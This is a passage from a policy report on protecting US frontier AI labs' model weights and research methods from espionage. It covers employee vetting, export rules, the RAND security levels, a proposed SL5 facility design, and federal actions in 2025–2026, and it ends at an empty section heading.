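Government-assisted vetting would fill that gap without a formal clearance. In the simplest version Mitch and colleagues describe, the lab would submit the names of people seeking sensitive jobs, and an agency would check them against its databases and answer pass or fail. The government has run similar programs for other industries. Port workers need a federal credential that requires identity, criminal and terrorism checks. Chemical plants once had to screen staff and visitors against the terrorist watchlist, and the program identified at least ten people with suspected terrorist links who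 had sought access.

In a fuller version, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency would investigate the person for risks such as links to foreign intelligence and share its findings with the lab. The lab would still decide whom to hire and what each person could use. This could cover foreign citizens, but Mitch and colleagues say it would need new legal authority. In June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which lists help with personnel vetting among the services agencies may offer AI companies.

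A security clearance is the government's finding that a person may see classified information. Employees cannot apply on their own; a federal agency has to sponsor them, normally because their employer has a classified contract. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government could also clear lab employees whose work is in the national interest but is not tied to a contract. Only US citizens are eligible. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to more than a year. LawAI adds that the rules on past drug use may disqualify or discourage people, especially in Silicon Valley.

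| | Private background check | Government-assisted vetting | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is eligible** | Anyone | Potentially anyone, including foreign citizens | US citizens |
| **Who sponsors it** | The lab | The lab, through an agency willing to help | A federal agency |
| **Typical time** | Days or weeks | No public figures for AI labs | Several months for Secret; six months to over a year for the highest access |
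| **Later monitoring** | Whatever the lab arranges | Depends on the program | Government checks of criminal, financial and terrorism databases |
| **What the lab learns** | The contents of the report | Pass or fail, or a finding on risk | Whether the government granted the clearance |

A clearance alone does not protect a lab's weights, because the weights are not classified. The lab could require a clearance for work on the weights, but it would then have to leave jobs unfilled for months or fill them with people who already had clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency already had a large backlog of investigations in 2025, and applicants from the labs would add to it.

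### How the checks would apply to three employees

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that labs match the depth of a check to the harm an employee could do. Checks might be lightest for a programmer who maintains the billing system, deeper for a tester who examines unreleased models, and deepest for an engineer who runs the storage system that holds the raw weights.

The programmer would face the lightest check. The lab would confirm their immigration status and search government lists of people American companies may not do business with. These searches are useless if the name is false, so the lab would have to verify the programmer's identity first. In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it expected people to keep applying for jobs under false identities.

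The tester asks new models for help with tasks such as designing a pathogen, to find out how dangerous the models are. Internal versions often have fewer safeguards than public ones, so the answers may be dangerous too. Just Security proposes a test from the State Department's arms export rules, based on whether an employee has "substantive contacts" with certain countries. The reviewer would look for regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, business or financial ties, and other behavior suggesting that the person might pass things on.

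Because the engineer can copy the whole model, this check would resemble the one for a security clearance. The engineer would fill in a long questionnaire, and investigators would apply the government's criteria, including foreign influence, loyalty to another country and money troubles that a spy could exploit. The checks would continue for as long as the engineer had access. If the engineer was a US citizen and an agency agreed to sponsor a clearance, the clearance could supply most of this. Otherwise the lab would need its own investigators or the tailored federal check, which still needs a legal basis.

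Checking only a few people also makes the results easier to use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thorough check flags half of all spies and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest employees. A lab that checks 4,000 people, two of them spies, can expect to flag one spy and about 200 honest people. If it checks only the 60 people who can move weights, one of whom is a spy, it can expect to flag about three honest people and has an even chance of flagging the spy. Investigators can look closely at three or four people without ruining anyone's career, but they can't do that for 200.

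This approach guards weights better than algorithmic insights. Someone with no access to the storage system may still hear about a new training method at lunch. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that the engineer in the October spy case at OpenAI is accused of planting a listening device in a company conference room and communicating with a member of the Saudi royal family. Such a device records conversations, so it threatens methods far more than weights. If Mahmood is right that many employees need to know some of a lab's secrets, the thorough check has to cover many more than 60 people and will produce more false alarms.

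A single check at hiring would also have missed Linwei Ding, who began copying files about three years after he joined Google. Continuous vetting by the government might not have caught him either, because its databases cover crime, debt and terrorism, not jobs at foreign startups. Google was better placed to notice, since it could see the uploads from its own network.

### When sharing a model counts as an export

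Under the Commerce Department's export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so the rule does not cover a Chinese citizen with a green card, though that person still can't get a security clearance.

Chipmakers, aerospace firms and universities have dealt with deemed exports for decades. They write technology control plans, which set out who may see what and under which conditions. The Commerce Department expects a plan to cover management's commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and regular self-checks. A chipmaker's controlled technology is mostly in files that the company can restrict access to. But a powerful AI model may generate controlled information when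 someone asks the right question, so Just Security recommends that labs record employees' questions to internal models and the models' answers.

Say the tester in the example is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. The Commerce Department allows certain releases to citizens of some partner countries without a license, but it has no comparable exception for Chinese citizens. The lab would have to apply for a license for the tester, submit a résumé, and keep the tester away from the controlled work until the department decided. Information with a direct military use falls under the State Department's stricter rules, and that department's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese citizens. The lab can't know in advance which rules will apply to a model's answer. Just Security therefore expects labs to exclude such employees from tests meant to draw out weapons information but let them use models for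 other work.

This arrangement assumes that the law controls particular answers and not the model as a whole, which the government has not settled. In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly required a license for any foreign person to use two of Anthropic's models, which shut out the company's own foreign employees. If that became the normal rule, the lab would have to bar the tester from the models altogether, even after a clean background check.

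### The California disclosure law

Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act governs background reports by outside firms. An employer who orders one must tell the applicant in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because an applicant should not see a counterintelligence assessment. A spy who read the report would learn what had aroused suspicion and could warn the next applicant.

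The law allows such checks but requires the employer to disclose them. It covers reports by outside firms, so a lab can probably avoid some of the difficulty by using its own investigators. A separate California rule bars employers from asking about criminal history on an initial job application, but they can ask later. Neither rule seems likely to stop a determined lab from vetting the few people who handle model weights, though both make vetting slower and legally riskier.

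Just Security offers two remedies. The federal government could do the sensitive part of the vetting, keep the evidence and send the lab only a recommendation on access. Or Congress could pass an override of the disclosure rules limited to a short list of sensitive AI jobs.

Both remedies would weaken protections for employees. People have a right to see these reports partly because the reports contain mistakes, and Mitch and colleagues warn that government databases can also flag people based on incomplete or outdated information. Someone who loses a job over a secret recommendation may never learn that an agency confused two people with similar names. Applicants who are denied a federal clearance can generally learn the reasons, as far as secrecy allows, and appeal. Government-assisted vetting for AI labs would need a similar procedure, and Just Security does not propose one.

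### Bar foreign staff or check them?

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That figure overstates how many people a citizens-only rule would exclude, since it includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad. More recently, MacroPolo, a research group that tracks AI talent, found that 38 percent of authors with papers at leading 2024 conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier, according to Just Security. Mahmood used the same figure for researchers at American institutions only, so it is safest to treat it as a sign that the share is above a third. The labs do not publish figures for their own staff.

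Some administration officials floated the idea of keeping foreign employees away from frontier models altogether before the president's June executive order, according to reporting by The Information that Just Security cites. Objections from industry kept it out of the order. After the arrest at OpenAI, Sexton (2026) raised the subject on the conservative site Hot Air in *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?*

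The GATE Act, a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, would restrict Chinese citizens' access to the government's national laboratories, according to IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026). Chinese citizens made more than 5,000 visits to the labs in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Energy Department data. The senators point to China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges citizens to help the country's intelligence services. The bill does not cover private AI companies, but the senators' argument would apply equally to them.

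The strongest reason for nationality restrictions is that Chinese officials could threaten an honest researcher's parents years after the lab had finished its background check. Background checks screen for signs of disloyalty, so they would not predict this. Continuous vetting would detect it only if the researcher's behavior changed or the researcher reported the threat.

Those who prefer risk-based checks reply that a ban would do more harm than good. Just Security argues that China is the main alternative employer for these researchers and actively recruits them, so a ban would send some of the people who built the American lead to work for the competition, legally taking their knowledge with them. Mitch and colleagues are similarly concerned that requiring clearances could shrink the pool of researchers and slow American progress.

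The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Just Security proposes judging each case by contacts and conduct instead of nationality. But a researcher who grew up in Shanghai and phones home every week has continuing contact with Chinese citizens and perhaps travels there regularly, which are two of the warning signs in the test applied to the tester. A risk-based check would therefore flag most Chinese-born employees in sensitive jobs. An investigator would then review each of them and could approve them, so the system's fairness depends on how many investigators there are and how willing they are to approve someone who might later embarrass them.

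Screening by nationality would also miss some threats. A rule against Chinese citizens would not have stopped an engineer working for Saudi Arabia, and it would not cover an American who needed money. A ban on all foreign citizens would go further, but labs would lose many more staff. A lab could reasonably be strict about foreign ties for the few people who can move raw weights, since it would lose few staff by doing so, but the case for a ban is much weaker for the thousands who cannot.

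### Hiring from the intelligence agencies

The labs are already building some of this capacity themselves. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to data from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs that Ma reports. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before, and the chipmaker Nvidia hired 16. Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000. The counts depend on how Revelio classifies jobs, but the increase is too large to be a result of classification alone.

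Some of the recruits held senior posts in government. Paul Nakasone, who used to run the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic named David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, to its national security advisory council. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent almost 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI has also recruited from the CIA, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* investigation. Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, monitoring the company's own staff.

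AI labs have also adopted security measures without a federal mandate. OpenAI has installed turnstiles and tented areas, and it uses separate rooms for internal meetings and meetings with outsiders. The Meta lab working on the most advanced models has a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice presidents need permission to visit. Anthropic says it vets staff strictly and monitors them for signs of insider risk.

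Former officials should make government warnings more useful, because they know what a tearline leaves out and whom to call about it. Some may still hold clearances, but they lose access to government files, so a former FBI agent at Anthropic cannot look up a job applicant in the bureau's records. The labs also compete with the agencies for the same people. An experienced officer who moves to a lab makes that lab safer but leaves the government less able to help the others. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm, said that demand exceeds the supply of people with the right experience. Anthropic's 33 recruits this year outnumber CAISI's entire staff in March.

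Checks on engineers also miss the people at the top. Nvidia's chief executive lost his job in November after admitting to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board does not think she obtained any company or national secrets, and China denies any espionage. An executive without access to model weights may still know the company's plans, suppliers and customers, and few security officers want to question their boss about his or her private life. Eric O'Neill, who used to hunt spies for the FBI, told *Fortune* that companies should train executives to recognize manipulation and give colleagues a way to step in when an executive won't listen.

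## What would a hardened facility need, and who would build it?

Vetting lowers the chance that a lab gives a spy access to its model weights, while hardening the network, the chips and the building limits how much a spy can take after getting in. Most people in this debate measure such protection on a scale from RAND (2024), which has five security levels, SL1 to SL5. RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and the AI labs, sorted attackers into five classes by staff, time and money, and listed the defenses that would probably stop each class.

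### Five classes of attacker

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources of one operation, at most | Main defenses it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Access controls, multifactor login, a reputable cloud provider |
| **SL2** | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers; outside security tests |
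| **SL3** | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Few people with access; software that lets staff use weights without copying them |
| **SL4** | Most operations by state hackers | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; chips that protect weights while using them |
| **SL5** | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; very few trusted suppliers |

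Each level includes the defenses of the levels below it. RAND also asks for more independent layers of protection as the attacker gets stronger, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

The researchers listed 38 routes to the weights in nine categories, which include unauthorized code, stolen credentials, physical entry, tampering by suppliers, and bribery or blackmail of staff. Excellent defenses against one category don't protect against the others, which is a large part of why the higher security levels cost so much. Eight of the routes are probably feasible for states but not for criminals, so a lab that has only fought off criminals may not have prepared for them.

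A lab might need either SL4 or SL5 to stop a Chinese operation. RAND estimated that the leading states can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind that requires SL5. Whether a lab needs SL5 therefore depends on whether Beijing would make it one of its few top targets.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a number in the low tens. A lab that claims to meet SL4 is therefore claiming to have adopted a list of measures, and experts disagree about which attackers those measures would stop. RAND called SL5 "currently not possible."

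In May 2025 no lab had publicly stated its security level, according to Thiergart's 2025 conference talk *Security*. Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were far behind. The labs' published plans were also modest. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo pointed out that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no specific measures for a comparable model. These frameworks date from 2025, before most of the labs' recent counterintelligence hiring, so they may understate what the labs do now.

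### Inside an SL5 site

Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA all contributed. The group published its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March. It covers only the measures that take years to prepare.

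They wrote the draft as a supplement to the catalog of security controls kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), published a month earlier, also recommended supplementing the catalog. FAI found that the common standards are poorly suited to AI training. Conventional defenses inspect the traffic that enters and leaves a data center, but most of the traffic in a training cluster runs between the chips, in volumes that monitoring tools may not be able to handle. A long training run also saves regular copies of the unfinished model in case of a crash, and a thief could steal any of them.

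The design starts with a network with no internet connection. Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the machines that work directly on the protected weights. Only software the lab has tested and digitally signed can run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. Researchers would use the model from the wider isolated network, where they could still run untested experiments on confined machines. This network could extend to an office in San Francisco over encrypted lines if the office met the same building rules.

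These rules would slow down research. An engineer who now repairs a failing training run by trying fixes on the live system would have to write the fix elsewhere, test it, get it signed and then install it. Each enclave must also fit in one building, and enclaves cannot exchange large amounts of data over a network, so training one model across several sites might become impossible. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that labs could get around this by moving encrypted drives between sites once a day to combine their results.

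Hardware would cap how much data can leave an enclave each second, regardless of who requests it. As an invented example, suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the cap is 100 kilobytes a second. A token of text takes about four bytes, so the cap allows 25,000 tokens a second, enough for 500 researchers to each receive 50 tokens a second. A thief who took over the whole allowance would need about 230 days to remove the weights, and the researchers would notice that the model had stopped answering.

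RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought they were extremely useful and would barely disrupt legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Much depends on the number of users, because a cap that is generous for 500 researchers would be unworkable for a public chatbot.

The chips would have to protect the model weights even if an attacker controlled the host computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't fully do this, according to Thiergart and colleagues, because some of their protections depend on the host's processor. Commercial chipmakers also leave physical attacks out of their security plans. New security features take years to design, so a lab has to persuade its chipmaker to add them long before it needs them, and it has limited bargaining power because there are so few chipmakers.

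The building would follow the government's construction standards for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which include soundproofed walls, no windows unless safety codes demand them, shielding against radio signals, and entrances with two interlocking doors. Staff could not bring in wireless devices. Guards would have to answer an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material had been left in the open, or within 15 minutes if it was locked away.

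At least two people with the lab's highest internal clearance would have to be present in a secure area at all times. They would escort everyone else, including repair technicians and colleagues one grade below them. Two people would also have to approve any sensitive operation on the weights. These rules would take staff time, but one disloyal employee could no longer do much alone. This matters because Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can stop a strong state, and they list the question as unresolved.

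The design is weaker against sabotage than against theft. Labs need outside data to train models, and that data may contain the kind of doctored text that worries Mahmood. The draft calls for holding all outside data in a separate area until it passes screening, but acknowledges that the best available screening fails against sophisticated attackers.

### Secrets that fit in a sentence

An enclave can protect weights but not what researchers know. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's scale to the methods for building models. Drawing partly on a workshop with 20 experts, it defines five insight levels for the same five classes of attacker. It also lists 44 routes of attack. Six of these, such as surveillance and leaks by former employees, apply specifically to insights.

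The experts worried most about spies who recruit or befriend staff, and about employees who say too much at conferences or parties. They rated several routes as feasible even for amateurs because they rely on the lab's mistakes. The first two insight levels address many such mistakes with ordinary measures, such as better training and proper procedures for departing staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these levels to be only a small burden.

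The main defense at the higher levels is to divide knowledge so that nobody has all of it. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. At level 3, the lab sets up formal compartments, each with an access list. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, and staff must report certain relationships, follow strict travel rules and work remotely only from approved places. At level 5, remote work on the secrets ends, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and some staff might live on site.

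Ball's warning that top engineers would refuse to move to rural North Dakota applies much more to these rules than to locking up weights. The rules also interfere with research, since AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Most of the experts who wanted strong measures accepted that the drawbacks would be serious. They and their critics mainly disagreed about whether protecting a given secret justified those drawbacks.

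A lab can protect the two assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of weights at level 4 and insights at level 2. A gap like this seems sensible for most labs, because a researcher who resigns over a travel ban takes the secrets along. But level 2 would leave insights open to disloyal employees. Level 3 is the lowest level that should stop them, so it looks like the minimum for a lab worried about another Linwei Ding.

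### How much, and how long?

The published figures for the cost of SL5 are guesses. Ladish's figure is a third of an AI company's budget. Nevo estimates that full-scale government facilities would need tens of billions of dollars, at least 200 times the largest annual budget that the America First Policy Institute requested for CAISI. The two figures cover different things, so they can't be used to check each other.

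None of these writers estimates how much SL5 would slow research, so the figures here are illustrative. If American labs have a seven-month lead and SL5 slows them by 10 percent while Chinese labs continue at their present speed, the Chinese labs gain a tenth of a month every month and catch up after 70 months, or nearly six years. If the slowdown is 30 percent, they catch up in less than two years. This assumes that better security does not slow the Chinese labs at all, which is too pessimistic if they depend on stolen methods. The arithmetic still suggests that American labs could stay ahead for several years with a modest slowdown but not with a severe one.

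RAND's 2023 interim report contains the best-known estimate of the time needed, which is up to five years for some of the research, not including construction. Ladish, who repeated the estimate in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, did not know whether it was right. In its final report, RAND wrote only that some of the measures "may require years to implement." Five years from 2023 would end in 2028, which fits the Task Force's target, but the Task Force only started in March 2025.

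Others hoped to go faster. Nevo proposed a government effort lasting two to three years. Thiergart said in 2025 that the work needed to happen in one to two years and was probably already three years late. The Task Force wants SL5 mainly to protect a lab that is close to automating AI research, and its draft notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Even if the Task Force meets its schedule, the protection could arrive a year after the model it is most meant to protect.

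Nevo wants the country to develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them. He argues that developing them would not in itself slow AI progress, which makes sense because research on tamper-resistant chips doesn't inconvenience anyone at a lab. But someone has to decide to switch in time. If a lab learns only after training that its model is dangerous, and then takes six months to move to SL5, the weights will spend those months on less secure machines.

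### Labs, landlords or the army

The labs could build secure sites themselves with federal advice. In July 2026 NIST published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which responds to the Action Plan's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centers, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). That month's NIST workshop agenda (2026) also listed talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a data center framework from CAISI. Because the advice comes from several sources, a lab could reasonably wait to see which version prevails before it starts building.

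If the government only gave advice, companies would stay in control and could start immediately, so this approach should appeal most to people who distrust regulators. But advice alone probably won't get a lab to SL5. Only the government and its contractors can use the strongest NSA-certified encryption devices or a federal program for buying chips from trusted factories. Nevo notes that the government has also withheld some of its own anti-tampering technology, and he wants it to license or release such technology to industry where it can.

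The labs would also need a reason to spend the money. Thiergart suggested rewarding those that reach SL4 or SL5 with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. Hammond has already asked for data centers to be exempt from environmental laws, with no security conditions attached. If Washington grants that request, it can no longer offer the exemption in return for better security.

Alternatively, the government could build secure sites and let the labs use them. Nevo proposes starting with a feasibility study and then building small pilot sites, which could run finished models but not train large ones. A pilot would test the technology and could also house a model whose developer recognized its dangers only after training. The government would then build and own full-scale sites, and public-private partnerships would run them, as they run the Energy Department's national laboratories.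 The government could recover part of the cost by charging the labs rent. Hammond also requested secure data centers for the Defense Department, but those would serve only the military's own work.

Shared sites would stop careful labs from losing ground to careless ones, since all could use the same protection. But the government would become the landlord of companies it sometimes has disputes with. Anthropic, for example, would hardly want its best model in a Pentagon building while the two were in dispute. The Energy Department, which Nevo names as another possible builder, has no such dispute with Anthropic. Putting several labs in one place would also give a foreign intelligence service a single target worth an enormous effort.

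The most drastic choice is to move the work onto federal or military land, on the model of Los Alamos, where scientists lived with their families and the government monitored their contact with the outside world. A base would come with fences, guards and officials experienced in keeping secrets. Thiergart agrees with Ball that top engineers would refuse to move, and thinks slow clearances and the number of foreign staff make other government methods a bad fit too.

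The Task Force's design removes part of this problem by separating the machines from most of the people. The enclaves could stand on a military base while researchers used them from a secure office in a city. This would work only if the connection could withstand attacks by a strong state, and Thiergart and colleagues are not sure any long-distance connection can. Federal land would then be useful mainly for its guards and perhaps for quicker construction, which a government-owned site elsewhere could also provide.

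A pilot site looks like the best use of the first federal money. It would cost far less than tens of billions of dollars, test whether researchers can work under these rules, and provide a place to secure one dangerous model in an emergency. Meanwhile, the labs can reach SL3 without a new building and largely without the government.

### Isolation and a product for a billion people

The strongest doubt is that a company cannot cut a model off from the internet and also sell it to a billion people. The invented cap shows the difficulty. Sending answers to a million people at 50 tokens a second each takes about 200 megabytes a second in total, and at that rate a thief could copy out a two-terabyte model in under three hours. Spreading the users over 100 sites would raise that to about 12 days at each site, but it would also create 100 copies of the weights to guard.

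RAND's 2024 SL5 measures isolate the weights "except for production use," and RAND called for research into specialized devices that could serve customers without exposing the weights. Nevo told AI Frontiers in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a lab at SL5 could keep running its models for users at all.

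Defenders of SL5 reply that only raw weights and unreleased models need it. Nevo said that most work in a lab does not require direct access to a frontier model's full weights, so the strictest rules would affect only small groups. The Task Force would let each lab decide which models are capable enough to need SL5. It expects labs to get more and more of the value of their best models from using them in their own research, and a few hundred researchers can work within a cap that would make a public chatbot useless.

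This reply meets most of the objection, provided that labs delay releasing their strongest models. If a lab releases a model three months after training it, SL5 protects the weights only until then, when they go onto servers used by customers. That still helps, because a model is most valuable to a thief while it is ahead of everything on sale. The protection would last much longer if the lab kept its best model for research and sold a smaller one.

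Restricting who may use a model protects it much less than isolating it. The outsiders who reportedly gained access to Mythos used a contractor's systems, which an isolated network would not have been connected to. But isolation would also shut out some people a lab wants to let in. King's federal cyber defenders, for example, could get early access to an isolated model only by working inside the lab's secure network or by running another copy in an equally secure facility.

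## What has Washington promised, and what has it delivered?

Between July 2025 and June 2026, the White House made three sets of promises related to frontier lab security. It offered help to labs that wanted it and required almost nothing in return. By early December 2026, the public results were a warning about distillation, a model-testing program with unpublished rules, a draft study of data center security, and sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with Linwei Ding. The White House does not appear to have announced any of the security partnerships that President Trump told agencies to form by October 3.

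### A few lines in the Action Plan

The AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, which Ball helped to draft, is a list of "recommended policy actions" and not an order. Among other things, it recommends that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies work with leading American developers to protect their technology from hackers, disloyal employees and other threats. It makes these agencies jointly responsible and sets no deadline. Trump signed three executive orders that day, on data center permits, AI exports and political bias in models, but none on protecting the labs.

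The plan's information-sharing center, which Hammond welcomed and which still had no timeline the following February, was meant to circulate warnings about AI security among operators of critical infrastructure, so the labs would not have been its main beneficiaries. It might have warned a power company about a dangerous flaw in an AI tool without alerting Anthropic that Chinese hackers were after its model weights.

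The plan's call for security standards for the most sensitive data centers has led to more action. NIST published its draft analysis a year later, but under the plan these data centers are meant for military and intelligence work, not for the labs' own research.

The tech right was not alone in wanting better lab security. In March 2025, while the administration was collecting ideas for the plan, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a defense think tank in Washington, urged it to work with companies to "uplift security requirements for AI labs and datacenters." Hammond's comment that month did not mention hackers or disloyal employees at the labs. The line that Ball and his colleagues wrote is closer to the CNAS request than to Hammond's, though it offers the labs help and CNAS wanted stricter requirements. Many others also submitted comments, so the resemblance does not show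 where the drafters got the idea.

### An order about hacking

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Its first section makes it federal policy "to protect American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries," according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Several of the instructions that follow concern the cyber defenses of the government, hospitals, banks and utilities, and one creates a clearinghouse under the Treasury for finding and fixing software flaws, but none deals directly with theft from the labs.

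Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That would cover a hacker who used Claude to attack OpenAI, but not an engineer who copied OpenAI's files with a valid password. The section cites the laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud by number, but not the espionage and trade secret laws that prosecutors used against Ding.

Section 3 gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design a voluntary framework for the labs' newest models, in which a developer could ask whether an unfinished model counts as a "covered frontier model." The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

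Like Hammond's proposal, the order selects models by their capabilities. But it covers only hacking and omits the tests he also wanted for whether models can help with weapons, and a company can choose not to ask.

The framework could still help a lab protect its weights. Officials may share their test results with developers, and a lab that learned from the NSA that its unfinished model was unusually good at hacking would have a strong reason to move it to a more secure system, though the order doesn't require the lab to do so.

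King published his request for a permanent fast lane after Trump signed the order, so the order could not have been a response to it. The order addresses his worry about theft by requiring "appropriate" protections against hackers and disloyal insiders as a condition of access, but the strength of those protections depends on what officials consider appropriate. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls the framework de facto licensing, but reports that it had still not been made public in mid-October. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether federal testers use a model on the lab's own servers or take a copy to a government network, where spies would have another chance to steal it.

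The program was running in some form by late August. The NSA had a key role in it and wanted access to every model, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

Section 3(c) is meant to reassure companies that feared regulation. Under it, nobody may read section 3 as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But it limits only that section, so officials could still use another law, and they soon did. Neither the order nor the memorandum that followed it mentioned export controls, which became a big part of the debate within weeks, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*. That same month, the Commerce Department briefly required licenses for two of Anthropic's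 models. A lab could not have sued over a breach of 3(c) either, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

### Help for the willing

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which comes closest to what the tech-right writers had asked for. Most of it is about getting AI into the military and the intelligence agencies quickly. But according to the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), section 4(c) directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" within 120 days. The partnerships should help secure the country's most advanced AI, including against distillation.

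The agencies must form partnerships, but they can decide what to include. The partnerships "may include" threat intelligence, joint mock attacks, help with personnel vetting, better physical and cyber protection for data centers, technical support like that given to defense contractors, and security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone." An agency could probably satisfy the order by sending occasional bulletins to one willing lab.

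The last item is generous to the labs. Section 4(c) offers them the contractors' benefits without the reporting duty that Crovitz wanted or the security standards that Feith later proposed in return for help. Its limit to work that companies cannot do alone applies only to the research, so taxpayers could pay for guards at a data center whose owner could easily afford them.

"Willing" may also overstate how voluntary the security partnerships are. NSPM-11 creates a reserve of outside AI experts the government can call on, and the law firm Crowell & Moring asks whether joining it could become an informal condition of doing business with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. A lab that wants federal contracts might feel the same pressure to accept a security partnership.

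The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, a provision two experts highlighted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. One of those policies is that no company should be able to switch off or restrict an AI system that the military depends on, so a lab in a dispute with the Pentagon could lose its contracts. But agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for threat intelligence sharing. Section 4(c) also doesn't require a company to hold a contract, so a lab like Anthropic could in principle refuse the Pentagon's terms and still get warnings about Chinese hackers.

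### Which agencies got the job

Trump addressed the memorandum to 15 officials, including the director of the FBI, but section 4(c) gives the FBI no tasks. The FBI may join the security partnerships, but no one has told it to. This is easy to miss because press coverage, such as *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), presented closer ties with industry and the protection of models together. But the phrase "deep, proactive partnerships with industry" comes from a passage about giving national security staff the newest models without delay.

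The Secretary of Commerce is not among the 15 officials, so CAISI has no assigned part in the partnerships. Crovitz, Mahmood and Salvador had wanted it to be the labs' "front door" in Washington. Companies had already complained about having too many federal contacts. Under the memorandum, agencies are to coordinate their dealings with industry only "when practicable."

Besides forming partnerships, the Director of National Intelligence must give priority to collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens American security. This partly meets Mahmood's request for a formal intelligence estimate on Chinese AI, but the memorandum does not cover the effects of theft or the extent of state support, both of which he wanted included.

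The memorandum most resembles Mahmood's testimony of seven weeks earlier, which also gave the NSA's AI Security Center a leading part, but the White House may not have taken the idea from him. *After Mythos*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank outside the tech right, also proposed voluntary help for frontier developers from the center, as an extension of the NSA's existing partnerships with other industries. NSA officials could easily have come up with the idea themselves. Feith testified a month after the memorandum, so his request for a mission that included the FBI and the Commerce Department is better read as asking for more than the president had ordered.

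### What happened by October 3

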